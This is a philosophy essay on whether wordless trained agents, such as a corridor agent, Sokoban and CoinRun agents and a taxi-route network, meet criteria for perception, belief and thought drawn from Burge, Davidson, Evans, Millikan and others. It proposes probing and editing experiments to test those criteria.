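A 2-metre-tall door seen from 10 metres away takes up as much of the view as a 1-metre-tall hatch seen from 5 metres, but people still see that the door is bigger. Psychologists call this size constancy, and there are similar constancies for shape and colour. In a 2010 book, the philosopher Tyler Burge treated constancy as the minimum for objective representation. According to *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that constancies are sufficient for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary.

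Burge contrasts perception with the mere registration of a stimulus, as when an amoeba reacts to light. We can explain what the amoeba does by describing the light that reaches it. To explain vision, we also have to describe the scene beyond the eye, because the same pattern of light could come from many different scenes. The visual system automatically settles on one of them, and the result can be accurate or inaccurate. Perception of this kind doesn't require concepts or language, so a wordless agent could have it.

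The corridor agent doesn't need constancy, because a blue lamp always gives its network the same numbers. Suppose instead it had a camera and found food only behind tall doors. Researchers could record its activations as it looked at a tall door from 5, 10 and 20 metres. From the nearest distance to the farthest, the door's image would become a quarter as tall, but a state that represented the door's real height should stay the same. That state should also differ between the tall door at 10 metres and the hatch at 5 metres, although their images are equally tall.

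I know of no such test on the maze and game agents, most of which see their worlds from directly above. The closest result is from the taxi-route network, whose activations identified the same intersection after different lists of turns. But that network received no input from the intersections themselves, so this isn't perception.

Constancy may not be enough for perception. A camera with automatic white balance shows a sheet of paper as white in sunlight and under a yellow bulb, but few people would say that the camera perceives the paper. Burge can reply that perceptual states belong to a whole animal, which uses them to eat, find its way and avoid danger. A trained agent that acted on what its camera showed would come closer to this than the camera alone. Constancy may also be unnecessary for objective representation. Liang (2018) argues in *Is Perception the Origin of Objectivity?* that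 perception isn't the most primitive kind of objective representation. If so, an agent could represent the world objectively without passing the door test.

Burge also rejects the teleosemantic view that error is a failure of biological function. A predator alarm that goes off too often might benefit an animal by making it stronger and more agile, even though each false alarm is a misrepresentation. Papineau can accept this example, since he allows that most of a nervous monkey's eagle calls could be false, but he and Burge still disagree about where the standard of accuracy comes from. If Burge is right, the fact that state B helped the corridor agent earn reward isn't enough to show that the state has a condition of accuracy.

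### Acting on what is out of sight

Burge doesn't count perception alone as cognition. He says in *Reply to Block* that cognition involves further levels of processing. A belief can concern things that the believer isn't perceiving. Descartes thought that speech was the only certain sign of thought. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, he could have noticed that people can both speak and think about things unrelated to their present surroundings, and about things unrelated to what they are currently doing or need.

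Trained agents clearly have the first kind of independence. The philosopher John Searle gives the example of a dog that keeps barking up a tree long after the cat has gone out of sight. He says we can't make sense of this unless the dog still thinks the cat is up there. The case of the corridor agent at the junction is similar. Banino and colleagues' agent provides better evidence, because a false goal record sent it to a place where nothing could have attracted it.

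There is much less evidence for the second kind. Davidson says he understands what it would mean for it to have rained in Perth on 1 May 1912, though he doesn't care whether it did. The corridor agent carries B down the corridor without using it, but only because it will need B at the junction. Li and colleagues' robots kept almost no information they didn't need, though their training penalised surplus memory. When Bush and colleagues held their Sokoban agent still, its plans improved, so it was computing while it did nothing, but those plans were for the puzzle in front of it. To look for idle thought, researchers could let an agent rest between tasks and check whether states that stand for other places or objects recur unprompted.

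### Putting the parts together differently

Someone who can think that the cup is red and the door is green can also think that the cup is green. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans made this a condition on thought and called it the generality constraint. Anyone who can think that *a* is F, and who knows what it is for something to be G, must be able to think that *a* is G. They must also be able to think that other things are F.

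The corridor agent's one-bit memory has no parts to recombine. Suppose instead that the lamp's colour indicated one of eight doors, its shape indicated whether food or water was behind that door, and the agent needed food on some trials and water on others. The agent could store the 16 possible messages as unrelated patterns, or it could combine one of eight signals for the door with one of two for the contents. To test which it did, researchers could leave four of the messages out of training and see whether the agent handled them correctly. They could also patch in only the signal for water and check whether the agent then treated the same door as a source of water.

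Existing agents partly pass this test. Mini and colleagues could mark different squares of a maze and make their agent respond as though the cheese were there, though this worked much better for some squares than for others. The Sokoban agent can plan to push a box in any of four directions from different squares. Much of this flexibility comes from the design of the two networks, because each applies the same weights at every square.

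The generality constraint is harder to meet for thoughts about relations. It implies that if a dog can think that it is chasing a cat, it can also think that a cat is chasing it. Elisabeth Camp used the constraint in 2009 to argue that few animals have thoughts structured the way everyday talk about beliefs suggests. Pac-Man would be a good test for a trained agent, because the ghosts chase the player until the player eats a special pellet and can chase them. Researchers could look for a state that stands for chasing and see whether the agent uses it in both directions. An agent that had only learned "avoid" and "approach" would have no such state.

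Camp thinks that maps, as well as sentences, allow recombination. In "Thinking with Maps" (2007), she argued that thought could also have the structure of a map. A map that can show a church north of a river can show the church south of it, because the mapmaker can put the same symbol anywhere. If the blind navigators' memories work like this, they could meet part of Evans's condition without anything like grammar. But an ordinary map can't easily show that the food is behind one of two doors without showing which.

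Suppose the corridor had three doors and a white lamp meant that the food wasn't behind the middle one. If the agent found nothing behind the left door, it should go straight to the right door. José Bermúdez, in *Thinking without Words* (2003), suggested that animals can draw conclusions like this by using pairs of contraries, such as "present" and "absent", without having the concept "not". An agent could also succeed by treating the two outer doors as equally likely to hide the food and then ruling one out. Success would show that the agent can use the information in "left or right", but not that anything inside it works like the word "or".

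Jerry Fodor thought that believers need something like sentences in an inner language of thought. But *Minor arguments* notes that on his view they needn't speak or understand a public language. A policy with the right kind of recombinable parts could meet Fodor's condition without ever receiving any text.

### One state, several uses

Descartes also argued from animals' actions that they lack reason. He held that reason is a universal instrument, useful in every kind of situation, whereas animals' skills don't carry over to new circumstances. A kingfisher diving for a fish allows for the way water bends light, but shows no sign of applying the principle to anything else.

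Honeybees can apply a rule learned with colours to smells, which Descartes would not have expected. In a 2001 study, researchers trained bees to enter a coloured room and then choose the corridor with the same colour. When the researchers replaced the colours with smells, the bees chose the corridor with the same smell. Other bees, trained to choose the different colour, chose the different smell. An equivalent test would give a trained agent a new type of cue under the same rule, without further training.

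Bermúdez's account of belief explains why several uses matter. He treats a true belief as a state that, given a desire, causes an action that will satisfy that desire. So the same belief should lead to different actions when the desire changes. The belief that food is on the left should send the corridor agent left if it wants food, but right if the food has become poisonous and the agent wants to avoid it. The actual corridor agent has only ever used B to go left for food, so B could just as well be a trigger for going left.

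Some trained networks use a state in more varied ways. The taxi-route network uses its position signal to reach many destinations, and Banino and colleagues' agent could head for its recorded goal from different starting points. The blind navigators' memories were useful for the journey back as well as the journey out. These uses are all in navigation, but that needn't count heavily against the networks, since some psychologists think that animal and human minds are also collections of specialised tools.

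### Davidson's argument that belief requires language

Donald Davidson thought that a creature without language couldn't have any beliefs. Roskies, in *Davidson’s Master Argument*, sets out his main argument in three premises:

1. A creature that has thoughts of any kind, including desires and intentions, has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has language.

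If all three are true, nothing without language has thoughts. The first premise is the least controversial. It means that we can't say the corridor agent desires food while denying that it believes anything.

Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, explains the second premise with an example close to a trained agent. He imagines a robot designed to survive in a hostile place, with sensors, defensive strategies and the ability to learn, and denies that it thinks. It could make mistakes, but only from the point of view of the people who designed it for a purpose. A believer has to understand that a belief can be false. Someone who thinks there is a dragon in the closet and finds none is surprised, and Davidson holds that surprise involves recognising the difference between what one thought and what is the case. He allows that a creature might construct a "map" of its world, but without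 the idea that it was a map, the creature couldn't be wrong in his sense.

Researchers cannot refute this argument by finding and editing a map inside an agent. Davidson could accept their results, but he would say that to have beliefs, the agent must also understand that its map might be wrong.

Davidson supports the third premise with what he calls triangulation. A creature gets the idea of an objective world by responding to an object, noticing how another creature responds to it, and comparing the two responses. He thought this required the two creatures to communicate in language.

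Critics have attacked the second and third premises. Roskies points out that "the concept of belief" could mean several things, including the ability to understand that another person has a false belief. Many psychologists think children develop this ability at about four, but two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", so on this reading the second premise is false. If infants understand false belief before they can talk, as some studies suggest, the third premise is false instead.

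Having the concept might also just mean grasping that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Davidson treats surprise as a sign of this, and infants seem to be surprised long before they speak. In experiments that Karen Wynn published in 1992, five-month-old infants saw a researcher put one toy behind a screen and then another. They looked longer when the screen came down to reveal one toy than when it revealed two. Monkeys also look longer at unexpected outcomes.

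Peter Carruthers replies that surprise needs only a mechanism that detects a conflict between two contents, such as "there is a coin in my pocket" and "there is no coin in my pocket", and then directs attention to the evidence. The creature needn't think about its own beliefs. This undermines Davidson's case for the second premise, whereas Roskies uses surprise against the third.

If infants and monkeys show a grasp of error by looking longer, Davidson is wrong that this grasp requires language. If they show only that they detect a conflict, he needs another reason to think that believers must grasp more than that. *Animal Belief* (2000) offers one, arguing that a believer must be able to tell a change in its beliefs from a change in the world, and that this takes counterfactual thought and therefore language. *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) finds the argument unpersuasive.

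Bermúdez agrees with Davidson that animals can't think about beliefs, because he argues that thinking about a thought requires a sentence that expresses it. But he denies that animals need to think about beliefs to have beliefs about what they can observe. On this view, an agent with a learned policy could believe that food is behind a door without being able to consider whether that belief is well founded.

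### Could a policy be surprised?

Carruthers's account suggests an experiment. Researchers could add a grey lamp that gives no information about the food, then let the corridor agent open the left-hand door and find an empty room. If B stands for food on the left, the empty room should conflict with B after a blue lamp, but with nothing after a grey one. The room looks the same in both cases, so any difference in the agent's response must depend on what it remembers.

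A difference in activations wouldn't be enough, because the network might just still be storing the lamp's colour. The agent would have to do something useful about the conflict, such as searching the other room after seeing a blue lamp. The researchers should also use rooms and doors that had never produced such a conflict in training, so that the agent couldn't rely on a rule learned for that situation.

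Training algorithms already compute a kind of conflict when a critic's prediction of reward turns out wrong, and they use the error to change the weights. But this comparison usually happens in the training program, not in the policy, and it stops when training stops. The CoinRun agent gave no sign of surprise when the coin was missing. When Langosco and colleagues made the normally solid wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent ran through it instead of stopping to search.

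A stricter experiment could test the ability that *Animal Belief* requires. If the agent finds an empty room, someone may have moved the food, or the agent may have misremembered the lamp. Suppose it could go back and check a record of the lamp's colour. A blue record, matching its memory, would show that the food had been moved, while a yellow one would show that its memory was wrong. An agent that responded differently to the two discoveries, for example by relying less on its memory only after the second, would distinguish them in practice. Davidson might still deny that the agent had the concept of error, but it would be harder to say what it lacked.

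### Can an agent have just one belief?

Davidson also argued from holism, the view that a thought's content depends on its relations to other thoughts. He said that to wonder whether you are seeing a black snake, you must believe many other things, such as that snakes are animals and that seeing involves the eyes. No fixed list of beliefs is required, but you couldn't have the thought without some beliefs like these.

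This is a more serious problem for the corridor agent, which has only one bit of memory. Even if B is a belief about food, the agent has no other beliefs about what food is or where doors lead. Glock, in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, finds Davidson's main argument unconvincing but thinks the argument from holism helps to show how far thought requires language. He concludes that animals can have simple thoughts.

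The usual objection to holism is that no two people share all their background beliefs, so a strict version would imply that they never think about the same things. A weaker version avoids this by requiring only some connections, which trained agents could have to different degrees. The taxi-route network's signal for an intersection is connected to its signals for neighbouring intersections, because adding a legal move to the signal for one intersection tends to produce the signal for the next. This makes the signal much more a part of a system than B is, though much less than a person's idea of a street corner is.

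Davidson also doubted that we could ever say exactly what a speechless creature believes. A dog might believe that the cat is in the tree, or that the small furry thing is in the tallest thing in the yard. The philosopher David Armstrong replied that we can say what the dog's belief is about without claiming to say how the dog thinks of it. Allen and Bekoff, and Bermúdez, add that experiments on what an animal can tell apart would narrow the possibilities. Researchers can run such experiments on trained agents by replacing the cheese with other yellow objects or other kinds of food and seeing which ones the agent's state responds to.

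### Who corrects the agent?

A word differs from a private thought because other people can correct how someone uses it. If a child calls a fox "dog", her parents will tell her it isn't one, and she will usually change what she says. The teaching page *Donald Davidson* illustrates how such correction might begin, using two monkeys that each scream when they see a lion. In poor light, one mistakes a lion for a gazelle and gives the wrong response. The other sees both the lion and the mistake, and monkeys might in time develop a response to such mistakes.

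Roskies doubts this has to involve language, since the monkeys could correct each other through action. She also thinks triangulation can't be the source of the idea of an objective world, because a creature must already treat the other creature as part of that world. Still, triangulation may be important for words even if it isn't necessary for belief.

The engineers correct the corridor agent only in the sense that they reward or penalise its turns. They don't correct its use of B, and nobody besides the agent relies on B to find out where the food is. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts learned from the network but didn't correct it. So none of these systems has been shown to follow a public norm.

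To test for a shared standard, researchers could show the lamp to one agent and have another walk to the food, with only a signal passing between them. If the pair trained together, the signal might come to stand for the food's location, but it would still be closer to an alarm call than to a word. Researchers could then put agents from different pairs together and let each one object to signals it found misleading. If an agent changed its signals in response to objections, even after receiving its own reward, it would be guided by something like a shared standard.

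### Describing and directing at once

A hen that finds food makes a call, and her chicks come running. Ruth Millikan thought the call meant both "there is food here" and "come here and eat". In a 1995 paper she named such signals "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A honeybee's dance is another example, since it both shows other bees where the nectar is and sends them to it.

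Millikan thought that pushmi-pullyu representations were more basic than pure descriptions or pure orders. An animal can use a pure description only if it can combine the description with a goal, and it can use a pure order only if it can work out how to carry the order out in its present circumstances. A pushmi-pullyu representation connects a fact directly with an action, so the animal doesn't need either ability to use it.

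B fits the description well. It occurs when the food is on the left and makes the agent turn left, and nothing in the agent separates these two roles. We can therefore read B as both "the food is on the left" and "turn left". B can still be false as a description if the food is not on the left, even when the agent carries it out as an order.

It seems better to treat pushmi-pullyu content as a simpler kind of meaning, which language retains alongside statements and commands, than as a rival to meaning. It would be a rival if meaning had to consist of a belief-like state and a separate desire-like state, because B is neither. But people also use words to describe and direct at once. A parent who tells a child "We don't eat peas with our fingers" is both describing a custom and telling the child to stop.

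Pesonen's preprint *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling* offers a more radical alternative, which drops truth and reference as the defining features of representation. On this view, a mental model represents something if it is adequate for its user's purposes, as a simplified scientific model can be. B would then be good or bad for finding food, but not also true or false. This suits agents whose states mix facts with instructions. But it makes it harder to distinguish an agent that is wrong about where the food is from one that is right but acts badly. That distinction helped to explain why Leela sometimes found a checkmate and didn't play it.

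### The standards that philosophers apply to language models

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Their two standards are whether a model has internal representations of the world and whether it has robust dispositions to act. They divide the first into five conditions and argue that language models meet all of them. An agent without language also does fairly well on these conditions.

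| Condition on representation | Wordless trained networks |
| --- | --- |
| Internal states carry information about the world | Met, as probes show |
| These states affect behaviour | Met where edits redirected the agent |
| They take part in reasoning like that of everyday psychology | Partly met, as when the Sokoban agent replaces a blocked plan |
| Their structure mirrors what they represent | Partly met, as in the taxi-route network's record of streets |
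| Something like selection produced them | Met, through training |

One of Goldstein and Levinstein's main examples involves no ordinary language. Researchers trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it the board. A probe could then read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Editing those activations changed which moves the network predicted. The network also did equally well on games that began with an opening move missing from its training. These results are evidence about wordless networks as much as about language models, although the network learned to predict legal moves and its training did not reward winning.

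Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open on the second standard. Slight changes in a prompt's wording can make a language model behave very differently, so it is hard to credit the model with a stable goal. An agent built on a language model can carry out long plans, but it gets its objective from the user and often starts each session with no memory of the last.

The corridor agent is much more stable. It turns the same way after the same lamp every time, and training has built its objective into its weights, so it needs no instructions. However, it starts each trial with no memory of the previous one, and stability is easy for an agent that has only one task. The CoinRun agent also appeared to have a stable desire for coins, but it no longer appeared to have one when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin.

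The philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account of belief, which Goldstein and Levinstein quote, shows what is missing. On this account, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires, whatever they are, if the belief and one's other beliefs were true. A belief must therefore be able to serve more than one desire. Adams's rats met this requirement when they stopped working for sugar they no longer wanted. To find out whether an agent without language can meet it too, researchers would have to train the agent with goals that change from trial to trial, then give it a new goal and see whether it acts on what it already knows about the food.
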